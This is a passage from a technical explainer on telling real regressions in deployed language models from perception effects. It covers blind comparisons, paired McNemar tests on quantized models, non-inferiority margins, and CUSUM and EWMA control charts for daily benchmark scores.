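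Selective memory can make a stable model seem to decline only if people's attention shifts over time. If they always remember failures better than successes, the model will seem worse than it is, but it won't seem to be getting worse. Suppose a user at first remembers one in five answers, good or bad. After reading that the model has deteriorated, the user starts to remember three in five failures but still only one in five successes. If the true failure rate stays at 20%, failures rise from 20% to 43% of the answers the user remembers.

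Complaints can shift attention in this way, especially when they are as specific as the claim that GPT-4 grew lazy in December. They also prompt more complaints. If each one prompts an average of 0.8 more, ten original complaints grow to 50. If a news story raises that average to 0.9, the same ten grow to 100, even though no more people have had a problem themselves.

### Expectation and placebo effects

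Someone who expects a model to be worse may judge the same answer more harshly. Psychologists have studied a related idea in experiments on placebo effects and their negative counterpart, nocebo effects. Schwarz and Büchel (2015), in *Cognition and the Placebo Effect*, tested whether expectations change people's mental performance or only their perception of it. *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement* describes an earlier experiment in which people expected a tone of a certain frequency to improve or impair their thinking. The expectation strongly affected how well they thought they had done, but not their actual performance.

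*Placebo and nocebo interventions impact perceived but not actual proprioceptive accuracy* reports a similar result for 78 young people who received sham electrical stimulation of the elbow. Those told it would help or harm their sense of the joint's position changed their opinion of their accuracy, but their measured accuracy stayed the same. Other experiments did find effects on performance. In one that *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement* also cites, college students scored higher on a knowledge test because they believed the answers were being flashed subliminally.

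All of these people were judging themselves, and the same may not hold for people judging a machine. There is too little evidence on AI users to attribute any particular share of complaints to expectation. Expectation could also make results actually worse. A user who has lost faith in a model may write shorter instructions or give up after one attempt, and the user's log would then contain more failures even though the model had not changed.

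### The Gemini poll and the GPT-6 Astra complaints

The poll that Walker reported in November 2026 asked readers of the site Android Authority whether they felt that Google's Gemini had "gotten worse in recent months". About 60% said yes, just under 20% said no, 14.6% were unsure and 5.6% did not use it. Among users, just under 65% said yes.

With more than 1,200 votes, the sampling error would be less than 3 points either way if the sample were random. But these readers chose to vote, after the site had run a story about Reddit users who found Gemini "dumber". If only 30% of the readers who use Gemini thought it had got worse, and they were about 4.3 times as likely to vote as the rest, the result would still be 65%. The question also suggested a decline, and anyone who thought Gemini had improved could only vote "no". The voters were also not all judging the same system, since Google offers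 Gemini in many products.

The poll shows that several hundred people were dissatisfied enough to vote, which gives Google a reason to investigate. Some comments are also specific enough to check, such as one reader's estimate that Gemini's answers had become less comprehensive "by a factor of about five". Anyone with saved conversations could test that by sending the same requests again and comparing the answers. Polls would be more informative if pollsters asked the same question about several rival models, or repeated it every month with a random sample. An increase in dissatisfaction with Gemini alone would then be harder to attribute to a general rise in standards.

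OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drew complaints within days of its launch in September 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a short article on a Chinese news portal, reports that early praise gave way to posts saying the model had become less intelligent. Users in China seemed to be the most affected, and many alleged that OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. The article relies on forum posts and suggests that a shortage of computing power was the cause.

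It also notes that complaints of this kind follow almost every launch. Regression to the mean and fading novelty would produce this pattern, but so would overload, which is most likely at launch. Suppose one launch in five has a real fault, and complaints follow all of those launches and 90% of the others. Hearing complaints then raises the probability of a fault only from 20% to about 22%.

The details of complaints can be much stronger evidence than their number. If users in one region independently report the same symptom from the same day, and users elsewhere don't, users' rising standards can't easily explain it. Outsiders can also test the allegation about weaker models. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI released an update on 15 September and that some users found the problem eased, though not gone. That is modest evidence of a real fault, because people who complain on an unusually bad day will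 tend to see an improvement afterwards even if nothing is fixed. Such complaints are still worth taking seriously, since companies have later confirmed some of them.

### Blind comparison and advance logging

A single user can remove the effect of expectation by judging answers without knowing which are old and which are new. To prepare, while the model still seems fine, the user picks 20 requests typical of their work, sends each one in a fresh conversation and saves the first answer. If the user saved only impressive answers, which are partly due to luck, new answers would look worse beside them even if the model hadn't changed.

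When the user later suspects a regression, they send the same 20 requests again with the same settings. A friend or a short script then puts each old answer next to the new one in random order, with dates and other clues removed. The user picks the better answer in every pair before learning which one is old. If nothing has changed, each choice is like a coin flip, and the user has a 2.1% chance of picking the old answer in at least 15 of the 20 pairs. Where a task has a definite right answer, checking both answers against it is better than relying on taste.

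Comparing twenty pairs of answers can reveal only a large difference between the old and new systems. If the user would truly prefer the old system's answer 75% of the time, the old system will win at least 15 of the 20 comparisons in about 62% of such tests. If the user would truly prefer it 60% of the time, that happens in only 13% of tests. Requests about current events are unsuitable because the old answers go out of date.

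Blinding also doesn't stop a person's standards from rising. Chatbot Arena voters' standards rose even though the models were anonymous. Comparing new answers side by side with the old ones, rather than with a memory of them, solves this because the person applies the same standard to both.

For everyday work, the best protection against misjudging a streak is a log that the user starts before noticing a problem. Each entry needs the date, the type of task, whether the conversation was new, and what would count as success. The user should also rate the difficulty before seeing the answer, because a task tends to look harder after the model has failed it. The log should include every task, since routine successes are easy to forget. The user should also choose the comparison in advance, such as the first 100 tasks against the next 100, so that a run of failures doesn't influence where the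 second period begins. If hard tasks have become more common, comparing the two periods separately for hard and easy tasks will show whether the success rate fell within each group.

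## Comparing two versions on the same tasks

A user who compares saved answers with new ones is making a paired comparison. Both versions get the same tasks, so neither can score higher because its tasks were easier. Developers can do the same with a pass-or-fail benchmark by running the old and new versions on every task and checking which results changed. Miller urged evaluators to do this in 2024, when most published benchmark scores still had no error bars. He called the gain in precision "free" because pairing needs no extra runs.

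Both versions need the same harness, time limits and grader. Alternating between them, rather than running them on different days, makes a period of heavy load affect both. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, its saved results can serve as the baseline, but only if they include the result of each task and not just the average.

### Counting the flips

Suppose both versions attempt the same 50 tasks once each, with these results.

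| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 26 | 9 |
| Old version fails | 2 | 13 |

The old version passed 35 tasks (70%) and the new one 28 (56%). On 39 tasks the result was the same, which says nothing about which version is better. All the evidence is in the 11 flips: nine tasks newly fail and two newly pass. If there has been no regression, a flip is equally likely to go either way, so the number of new failures behaves like the number of heads in 11 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of nine or more is

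(55 + 11 + 1) / 2¹¹ = 67 / 2,048 ≈ 0.033.

This is the exact one-sided McNemar test, which Kübler and colleagues at Amazon proposed for checking whether a cheaper way of running a model has made it worse. Quinn McNemar's original 1947 test checks for a difference in either direction and uses an approximation. Testing only for regressions halves the p-value whenever the score has fallen, so the developer must choose the one-sided test before seeing the results.

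This p-value depends on more than the two averages. If the scores of 70% and 56% came from separate batches of 50 tasks, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.07. If they came from the same tasks but with 19 new failures and 12 new passes, it would be 0.14, because a gap of seven is less surprising among 31 flips than among 11.

The exact and approximate versions of the test can give p-values on different sides of 0.05. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of two models that differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 tasks. The approximate p-value was 0.049 and the exact one was 0.054, which is too small a difference to justify different conclusions.

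Keeping only the tasks that the old version passed would bias the test against the new one. Tasks can be selected using earlier runs, but not the baseline run itself.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Each task scores +1 if it newly fails, −1 if it newly passes and 0 if its result stays the same. The average score over N tasks is the observed drop in accuracy. Without a regression, the expected score is zero and each task's score has variance p_flip, the probability that the task's result flips, because the squared score is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the drop is therefore √(p_flip / N).

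The test signals a regression when the observed drop exceeds z_α standard errors, where z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test. For 80% power, the true drop δ has to lie a further z_β = 0.842 standard errors above that threshold. Setting δ equal to (z_α + z_β) × √(p_flip / N) and solving for N gives

N = (z_α + z_β)² × p_flip / δ².

Detecting a 2-point drop with a 10% flip rate requires 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.0004, or about 1,550 tasks. In an unpaired comparison near 50% accuracy, each version's score has variance 0.25/N, so the difference has variance 0.5/N. Replacing p_flip with 0.5 gives about 7,700 tasks for each version.

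The paired comparison would need about 770 tasks if the flip rate were 5%, and about 3,100 if it were 20%. A developer can get a first estimate of the flip rate by running the old version twice, though a real change will usually add more flips.

Pairing helps most when the two versions are alike. Kotawala found that it typically cut the required number of tasks by a factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of different models on a public leaderboard. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found a factor of 4.2 for compressed models and their originals, which agree more often than different models do. Kotawala also warns against adjusting the output of an unpaired sample-size calculator by hand. In one example, a common shortcut gives 515 tasks when the correct number is 1,028. Calculating the sample size directly from the flip rate avoids this error.

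Tasks on which the versions agree cost money to run but add nothing to the test, so Kübler and colleagues advise dropping tasks that are unlikely to flip. They ran Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, ten times on the 12,032 questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with a little randomness in the sampling. On 5,604 questions, the result was the same all ten times. Removing such questions nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86% of the flips caused by one kind of compression and 89% of those caused by another.

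Trimming the benchmark seems riskier for monitoring a deployed system. Compression mostly changes answers that were already borderline, but a faulty harness can break tasks that used to pass every time, and a trimmed benchmark no longer contains those tasks. Keeping a sample of them would be sensible. The drop in score is also larger on the trimmed set than on the full one, so it overstates the overall loss.

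### What the test found in compressed models

Kübler and colleagues tried the test on four open models, using six benchmarks with 25,282 tasks in all. Most of the changes were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Some versions quantized the weights, and others quantized the cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for text it has already read. The p-values here pool all the benchmarks.

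| Model and change | Change in accuracy (points) | Flip rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, identical rerun | +0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, different GPUs | +0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | −0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% | below 0.00001 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit cache | −0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 |
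| Llama 70B, 8-bit weights and activations (integers) | −0.61 | 4.2% | 0.00001 |
| Mistral Small, 4-bit weights | −0.87 | 10.6% | 0.00001 |

The rerun and the change of GPUs should make no difference in theory, nor should changing the serving software or the number of GPUs. The test flagged none of these four changes, although 1.3% to 2.8% of the results flipped. It flagged every version with 4-bit weights, including a version of the 70B model whose score fell from 57% to 18%. A spot check of that version with other serving software showed a much smaller drop, which pointed to a bug in the original software. The test also flagged a model that lost 2.6 points after many of its weights were removed.

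The 0.29-point drop was statistically significant because the benchmarks were large and few tasks flipped between pass and fail. The 70B model had 848 flips on 20,282 tasks, of which 453 were new failures and 395 were new passes. If flips were equally likely in either direction, we would expect about 424 new failures with a standard deviation of 14.6, so 453 is two standard deviations above the expected number. An unpaired comparison would have had a standard error of about half a point, too large to detect a 0.29-point drop. Still, a p-value of 0.025 is only moderate evidence when a study tests more than a dozen compressed versions. The drop is more believable because the same change caused a much clearer loss in the 8B model.

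### Combining several benchmarks

A developer who tests six independent benchmarks separately at the 5% level has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. The same problem affects leaderboards. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, reanalysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

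Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to get one p-value from several benchmarks. One of them, the pooled test, adds up the new failures and new passes from every benchmark and treats them as results from one large benchmark. It works best when a regression affects every benchmark a little, but a large benchmark with no regression can hide a serious regression on a small one.

The maximum-drop test looks for a regression concentrated in one benchmark. For a benchmark with b new failures and c new passes, it calculates (b − c) / √(b + c), which measures the imbalance in standard deviations, and takes the largest value across the benchmarks. To see how unusual that value is, it simulates coin tosses for all the benchmarks many times and counts how often the largest simulated value is at least as high.

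Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values, multiplies the sum by −2 and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per benchmark. Three benchmarks with p-values of 0.10, none significant alone, give a combined p-value of about 0.03. In simulations, this method did fairly well both when the damage was spread across benchmarks and when it was confined to one.

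The choice of test mattered for a version of the 8B model with only its weights stored in 8 bits. Across all the tasks, 577 newly failed and 549 newly passed, and the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21. But on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, 17 tasks newly failed and only four newly passed. The maximum-drop test and Fisher's method both gave p-values near 0.013.

Kübler and colleagues suggest raising an alarm if any of the three p-values is below 5%. That could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time, though the rate in their simulations was lower. A developer who wants to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5% can require at least one of the three p-values to be below 1.7%. By that standard, the 70B model's 0.29-point drop would not count as significant.

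### Several runs per task and graded scores

Running each task several times reduces the noise, but the repeats are not new tasks. If the 50 tasks above gave exactly the same results in ten repeats, counting every repeat would turn nine new failures and two new passes into 90 and 20, and the p-value would become tiny without any new information.

The solution is to average each version's results on each task and compare the averages. If the old version solves a task in four runs out of five and the new one in two, that task's difference is 0.4. A permutation test, like the one for basketball shots, gives the p-value. Here each shuffle randomly swaps or keeps the two versions' averages on each task. With hundreds of tasks, an ordinary paired t-test on the differences gives nearly the same answer.

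Averaging repeated runs can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed when most flips come from run-to-run variation. If an unchanged system flips on 10% of tasks, running 310 tasks five times gives the same standard error as running 1,550 tasks once, at least for testing whether the system has changed on those tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison, and by 8 in a paired one. Pairing and averaging together lower the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

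Kübler and colleagues used the permutation test on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, running every task 24 times. The test did not flag a rerun or the use of an 8-bit cache. Limiting the model to 32,000 tokens of text instead of 128,000 cut its accuracy from 65.6% to 58.6%, and the test flagged the drop.

The same method works for graded scores, and converting them to pass or fail discards information. On TruthfulQA, which compares a model's answers with reference answers, 8-bit weights lowered the average score from 59.2% to 58.2%. The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0014. Converting each score to pass or fail raised the p-value to 0.047.

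When another model grades the answers, the grading also needs to be tested. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, sampled the unmodified model twice on 220 prompts and had a judge rate every answer from 1 to 7. The true difference between the two sets is zero, and the measured difference was −0.05 (95% interval −0.18 to +0.08). Kaplan also tested a faster way of generating text that in theory does not change the distribution of answers. During development, this control revealed two software bugs that would otherwise have looked like drops in quality.

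*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts this design to a model's behaviour. It uses several paraphrases of each question and resamples whole questions to estimate the noise, because paraphrases of one question are not independent. McNemar's test needs a similar adjustment when related tasks tend to flip together. Behaviour that appears in very few answers needs other methods because it produces too few flips for any of these tests.

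### When a non-significant result is reassuring

Suppose five of 50 tasks newly fail and three newly pass. The p-value is 0.36, so the developer has no significant evidence of a regression. But the estimated drop is 4 points, with a 90% confidence interval from a 5-point gain to a 13-point drop, so the results fit a serious regression as well as they fit no regression.

To show that a new version is good enough, the developer has to state a margin, the largest acceptable drop. The null hypothesis of a non-inferiority test is that the new version is worse by at least that margin. The version passes at the 5% level if the upper end of the 90% interval for the drop is below the margin. An equivalence test also rules out a large improvement, so the whole interval must lie between minus the margin and plus the margin.

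A drop can be statistically significant and still acceptable. The 70B model's loss of 0.29 points had a standard error of 0.14, which puts the upper end of its confidence interval at about 0.5. With a 1-point margin, that version would pass a non-inferiority test, even though its drop was significant under McNemar's test. Similarly, in *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did significantly better in one language than in the other, but by less than 5 points, well within the benchmark's 10-point margin.

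The formula for the number of tasks still works, with the margin in place of δ. If the two versions are equal and 10% of tasks flip, a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin and 80% power needs about 1,550 tasks. An equivalence test needs about 2,140, because the estimate must stay clear of both limits. Singh's tables use the smaller figure for equivalence tests too, which gives those tests only about 60% power. If the new version is 1 point worse, it is only 1 point from the margin, and the non-inferiority test needs about 6,200 tasks.

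Few published comparisons show whether a new version is worse than the original or equivalent to it. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals and tested for equivalence within a 2-point margin. About 70% of the comparisons involving older community-made models, and 78% of those involving one vendor's newer models, showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence. Singh also examined 16 published claims that compression had done negligible harm. None stated a margin in advance or came with the task-by-task results readers would need to run the test. Most of the evaluations Singh could assess did use enough tasks by his standard.

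The margin should be based on how large a drop the application can tolerate, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises fixing it before seeing the data. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats a compressed model as lossless if it stays within the original's run-to-run variation. This criterion can miss a lasting drop that matters but is smaller than the noise in one benchmark run.

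A pass also applies only to the kind of work tested. Kaplan set a margin of 0.3 points on the seven-point scale, and a 4-bit version passed. A 3-bit version lost only 0.1 points on simple arithmetic problems but 1.1 on multi-step mathematics, so a developer who had tested only arithmetic would have missed most of the damage. The developer must also fix the number of tasks in advance, because checking the results after every batch and stopping when they look good raises the error rate.

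### When accuracy stays level but answers change

McNemar's test doesn't detect flips that cancel out. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that these flips are a real problem. In their main comparison, quantized models stayed within 2 percentage points of the originals' accuracy, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong.

Dutta and colleagues use the model's confidence to explain why damage to a model can correct as many answers as it spoils. When a model answers a multiple-choice question wrongly, the probabilities of its top two options tend to be closer together, so a small disturbance changes the answer more easily. In a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed but only 5.0% of the right ones did, and some of the changed wrong answers became correct.

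They also found that versions with many flips did worse on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation that GPT-4 graded. They argue that because a compressed model is supposed to imitate the original, developers should measure how much its answers differ from the original's as well as how many are right.

Kübler and colleagues reply that the 2-point threshold for a negligible difference was arbitrary, and that a proper test finds real losses well below it. They also point out that flips occur when nothing has changed. In their data, the 8-bit version of the 8B model that lost no accuracy had a flip rate of 8.7%, while the version with the 8-bit cache, which did lose accuracy, had a flip rate of 9.0%. They conclude that there is no principled null hypothesis for the number of flips.

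Later work supplies one by measuring how often an unchanged system flips. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, ran a small model on 3,380 tasks, and sending the same requests in a different order flipped 1.7% of the results. Seven speed-up features that should not affect the answers flipped no more than that, but an 8-bit cache flipped 3.4%. Compared with one baseline run, the cache made 63 tasks newly right and 61 newly wrong, which is no detectable loss of accuracy (McNemar's test, p = 0.93). With batch-invariant kernels, reordering caused no flips and the cache still flipped 3.9%, so the cache had clearly changed the system.

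One pair of baseline runs is too few to measure the normal flip rate. Any two of Rane's three identical runs differed on 25 to 62 tasks, and a check based on the pair that differed least wrongly rejected the third run. Rane recommends at least three baseline runs.

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, studied models that choose from fixed options, such as which of 77 requests a bank customer is making. Restarting the server, or changing the serving software, batch size or kernel, flipped at most 0.9% of decisions, while compressing the models to 4 bits flipped between 3.5% and 5.8%. The score of one 4-bit version of the larger model changed by a net six questions out of 31,275, although 436 decisions got worse and about as many got better.

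More flips than an unchanged system produces are evidence of a change, and more new failures than new passes are evidence of a regression in average accuracy. A provider choosing between two versions for millions of users may care mostly about the average. A company that has built and tested its product around particular answers has good reason to care about the 436 affected tasks, though it should rerun them several times on both versions before complaining.

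## Control charts for a score measured every day

A paired comparison needs two known versions. When a provider changes a system without announcing it, outsiders don't know when the old version ended, so they can't make one. A developer can instead run a set of tasks every day and watch the score. The score will rise and fall even when the system hasn't changed, so the developer needs a rule for deciding which falls to investigate.

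In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs separated the variation in manufactured products into two kinds. Common-cause variation, as engineers now call it, comes from the many small influences always present in a process. Special-cause variation comes from something new, such as a worn tool. In a daily model score, random token sampling and chance differences in the day's tasks are common causes, while a new system prompt or a misconfigured server is a special cause.

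*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that engineers who adjust a process in response to common-cause variation make its output more variable. The statistician W. Edwards Deming called this tampering, and a developer who rewrites a prompt after every poor score is doing the same thing.

### Shewhart's three-sigma chart

Shewhart's control chart plots each measurement around a baseline, with limits three standard deviations (three sigma) above and below it. Suppose a coding assistant has a true success rate of 55%, and a developer gives it 50 fresh tasks every day. The standard error of the daily score is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 50), or 7.04 percentage points. The limits are therefore 21.1 points from the baseline, at 33.9% and 76.1%. A developer who cares only about regressions can ignore the upper limit.

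The average run length is the mean number of measurements before a chart raises an alarm. It should be long while the system is stable and short after a lasting drop. A three-sigma chart decides whether to raise an alarm from that day's score alone, so if the probability of an alarm is q each day, the average run length is 1/q days.

If the system is stable, the normal approximation gives a 0.00135 chance each day of a score below the lower limit, or one false alarm every 741 days on average. With both limits, it is one every 370 days. If the success rate falls to 45% and stays there, the daily chance of an alarm rises to 0.057, and the first alarm takes 17.5 days on average. Testing each day's score at the usual 5% level would give a false alarm about every 20 days.

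The waits vary widely around these averages. After the 10-point drop, the chart has a 17% chance of raising no alarm in the first 30 days. A stable system has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm in its first year. For shorter periods, *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance of a false alarm: the number of days times the daily false-alarm probability. For 30 days, the bound is 4%.

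The normal approximation is also rough here, because the number of solved tasks must be a whole number. A score below 33.9% means 16 or fewer successes. With exact binomial probabilities, the delay is 23 days and the time between false alarms is about 1,150 days. If the alarm went off at 17 or fewer successes, the delay would be 13 days and the time between false alarms about 450 days.

### Adding up the shortfalls

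The three-sigma chart is slow because it ignores earlier scores. Five days in a row at 45% would be good evidence of a drop, but none of them would come near the limit. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the shortfalls. To detect drops, Page's cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, starts from S₀ = 0 and calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (μ₀ − xₜ) − k),

where xₜ is the score on day t and μ₀ is the baseline. It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit h.

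Without k, random errors would make the sum wander further and further from zero. Subtracting k each day pulls it back down while the system is stable. Resetting negative sums to zero prevents a run of good days from hiding a later drop. In *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to detect. For a 10-point drop, k is 5 points, so each day adds 50% minus that day's score to the sum.

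In this made-up series, the true success rate falls from 55% to 45% on day 6, and h is 25 points.

| Day | Score | 50 minus score | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | −8 | 0 |
| 2 | 48 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 56 | −6 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | −10 | 0 |
| 5 | 54 | −4 | 0 |
| 6 | 46 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 42 | 8 | 12 |
| 8 | 52 | −2 | 10 |
| 9 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 48 | 2 | 22 |
| 11 | 44 | 6 | 28 (alarm) |

No score comes near the three-sigma limit of 33.9%, but the sum passes 25 on the sixth day of the regression. The estimated start of the drop is the day after the sum was last zero, which here is day 6. The average score since then is 45.3%, though such estimates tend to exaggerate a drop because an alarm usually follows an unlucky day.

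The sum also measures the evidence for a 45% success rate over a 55% one. Each point that a day's score falls below 50% multiplies the ratio of its likelihood under 45% to its likelihood under 55% by about 1.22. Bourazas cites a proof by George Moustakides that no chart with the same average time between false alarms detects the target shift faster.

The slides also give an approximate formula for the average run length, which the statistician David Siegmund devised. With everything measured in standard errors, b = h + 1.166, and d equal to k minus the true drop,

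average run length ≈ (exp(2db) − 2db − 1) / (2d²).

In the example, k is 0.71 and h is 3.55. With no drop, d is 0.71 and the formula gives about 800 days between false alarms. After the 10-point drop, which is 1.42 standard errors, d is −0.71 and the average delay is 5.7 days.

### A moving average that favours recent days

S. W. Roberts proposed another way to use earlier scores in 1959. The exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA, starts from the baseline and calculates

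zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁,

where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.2, today's score has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16% and the day before's 12.8%. With λ at 1, the chart becomes Shewhart's.

The variance of this average settles at λ / (2 − λ) times the variance of a daily score. For λ = 0.2 that is one-ninth, so the standard error falls from 7.04 points to about 2.3. A limit set 2.86 of these standard errors below the baseline is at 48.3%. For the daily scores in the table, the average drops below this limit on day 11, when it reaches 47.9%, so this chart raises its alarm on the same day as the cumulative sum.

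| Chart | Alarm when | Average days to detect a 10-point drop | Average days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma | score is below 33.9% | 17.5 | 741 |
| Cumulative sum | sum is above 25 points | 5.7 | about 800 |
| Moving average | average is below 48.3% | about 6 | about 740 |

Which chart detects a shift fastest depends on the size of the shift. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares general-purpose versions of the three charts, with limits on both sides. For a shift of half a standard error (3.5 points in the example), the three-sigma chart takes an average of 155 days, the cumulative sum 38 and the moving average 40. For a shift of three standard errors (21 points), the three-sigma chart is slightly faster, averaging 2.0 days against 2.6 for the cumulative sum and 2.4 for the moving average. According to the textbook, people often run a three-sigma chart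 and a cumulative sum together. In the example, that would bring false alarms to about one a year.

### Fewer false alarms or a shorter delay

Raising the limit h makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. With a limit of 15 points instead of 25, the cumulative sum would detect the 10-point drop in 3.7 days but give a false alarm every 100 days. With a limit of 35, it would take 7.7 days to detect the drop and give a false alarm about every 6,000 days. Each 10 points added to the limit delays detection by about two days and makes false alarms nearly eight times rarer. For a single chart, that is worth the delay unless two more days of a regression would do serious harm.

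A strict limit matters more when there are many charts. If a developer monitors 20 independent scores and each chart gives a false alarm every 741 days, the developer will get a false alarm about every 37 days. The statistical software company SAS publishes tables of average run lengths for many combinations of h and k.

Smaller drops take much longer to detect. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the detection delay of a cumulative sum is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the drop. In the example, a chart tuned to a 10-point drop detects a 5-point drop in 22 days on average. Retuning it for 5 points, with the same rate of false alarms, shortens this only to 17 days. Running more tasks each day helps far more. At 200 tasks a day, even the simple three-sigma chart would detect the 10-point drop in 2.3 days on average, instead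 of 17.5.

A developer can also update the sum after every task instead of once a day. He et al. do this to monitor companies that host the same open model, with an alarm threshold of log(100), or about 4.6. With the example's success rates, a chart with that threshold would detect the drop after an average of 185 tasks, or less than four days. But it would give a false alarm about every 5,300 tasks, or 105 days.

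### Setting the baseline

So far we have assumed that the baseline is known exactly, but in practice the developer has to estimate it from a period when the system seems stable. The standard error of that estimate is 7.04 points divided by the square root of the number of days, or 1.4 points for 25 days and 0.7 for 100.

Even small errors in the baseline affect how often the charts give false alarms and how quickly they detect a real drop. If the developer sets the baseline at 57% when the true rate is 55%, the time between false alarms falls from 741 days to about 300 on the three-sigma chart. On the cumulative sum chart it falls from 800 to 140, because the chart adds the same error to its sum every day. If the baseline is two points too low, false alarms almost disappear, but the average delay in detecting the 10-point drop rises from 5.7 days to 8.4. A baseline estimated from 25 days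 of scores has about an 8% chance of being at least two points too high, compared with about 0.2% for one estimated from 100 days.

Error in the estimated standard deviation causes a similar problem. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* shows that the usual estimate, from 25 small samples, is too low half the time and more than 10% too low one time in ten. An estimate 10% too low would shorten the time between false alarms on the three-sigma chart from 741 days to about 290. *Estimated Phase II Weibull control chart for monitoring times between events* (2025) simulated a different kind of chart and found that at least half raised false alarms more often than intended when the baseline was estimated.

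The textbook's remedy is to widen the limits. In its example, with 100 baseline observations, widening the limits of a moving average chart by 15% gives 90% confidence that false alarms will be no more frequent than intended. The wider limits delay real alarms only slightly.

Waiting 100 days is often impractical when providers release new versions every few months. Running five sets of 50 fresh tasks a day for 20 days gives the same sampling error, but you learn less about how much conditions vary from day to day. Running several sets a day for about a month seems a reasonable compromise, with wider limits at first.

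Each announced model version needs a new baseline, as does each new harness, task set or grader. Suppose a new version succeeds on 62% of tasks, but the developer keeps the old baseline of 55%. If the new version later falls to 52%, the chart registers a drop of only 3 points instead of 10, and the cumulative sum takes an average of 68 days to raise an alarm. A paired comparison is the right test of whether the new version is worse than the old one, and it can give an answer before the new baseline is ready.

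A control chart can't reveal a fault that is present from the start, because the fault becomes part of the baseline. In the long conversations studied in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, accuracy collapsed before any detector had a stable reference period. The study's original monitor also needed 20 turns to form its first average and then skipped the next 20 averages. It therefore could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first planned change in difficulty came at turn 34.

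A cumulative sum can start above zero when there is reason to suspect a problem, for example after a provider says it has fixed a fault. With the textbook's settings, starting at half the limit cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard error from 10.4 days to 6.4. The time between false alarms falls only from 465 days to 430.

### Reused tasks and related days

If a developer reruns the same tasks every day, the binomial formula gives control limits that are too wide, because it includes the variation from drawing new tasks. On 50 tasks that flip as often as those in *WatchPoint*, the true standard error is 3.4 points, but the formula gives 7. Three-sigma limits based on the formula would be 21.1 points from the baseline, which is more than six true standard errors, and the chart would take about five years on average to detect a 10-point drop. With limits based on the true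 standard error, it would take two days.

The binomial formula can also make the limits too narrow. Suppose daily conditions, such as heavy traffic, shift the whole score with a standard deviation of 3 points. At 50 tasks a day, the three-sigma chart would then give a false alarm about every 350 days instead of every 741. At 500 tasks a day, where the binomial error is only 2.2 points, it would give one every 27 days. The larger test is better at detecting changes, but many of the changes it detects come from these daily conditions.

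Taking the limits from the observed spread of the daily scores solves both problems. Chauvin and colleagues did something similar when they checked 189 model endpoints every hour for more than four months. They reported a change only when their statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean for that endpoint and also large in absolute terms. Such a high threshold makes sense because four months of hourly checks gave over half a million chances for a false alarm. A one-sided three-sigma rule would have produced more than 700 false alarms even if the statistic had followed a normal distribution.

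When bad days tend to follow bad days, wider limits may not be enough. In an example from Bourazas, a cumulative sum designed to give a false alarm every 200 days gives one every 38 days if neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5. The usual remedy is to predict each day's score from the day before and chart the prediction errors, which are roughly independent. This makes a lasting drop harder to detect, because the predictions adapt to it. With a correlation of 0.5, a 10-point drop appears as a 10-point error on the first day and a 5-point error on each later day.

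Limits based on the differences between neighbouring days are also too narrow in this case. With the same correlation, limits meant to be three standard deviations from the baseline are only 2.1 away.

### Extra rules and repeated tests

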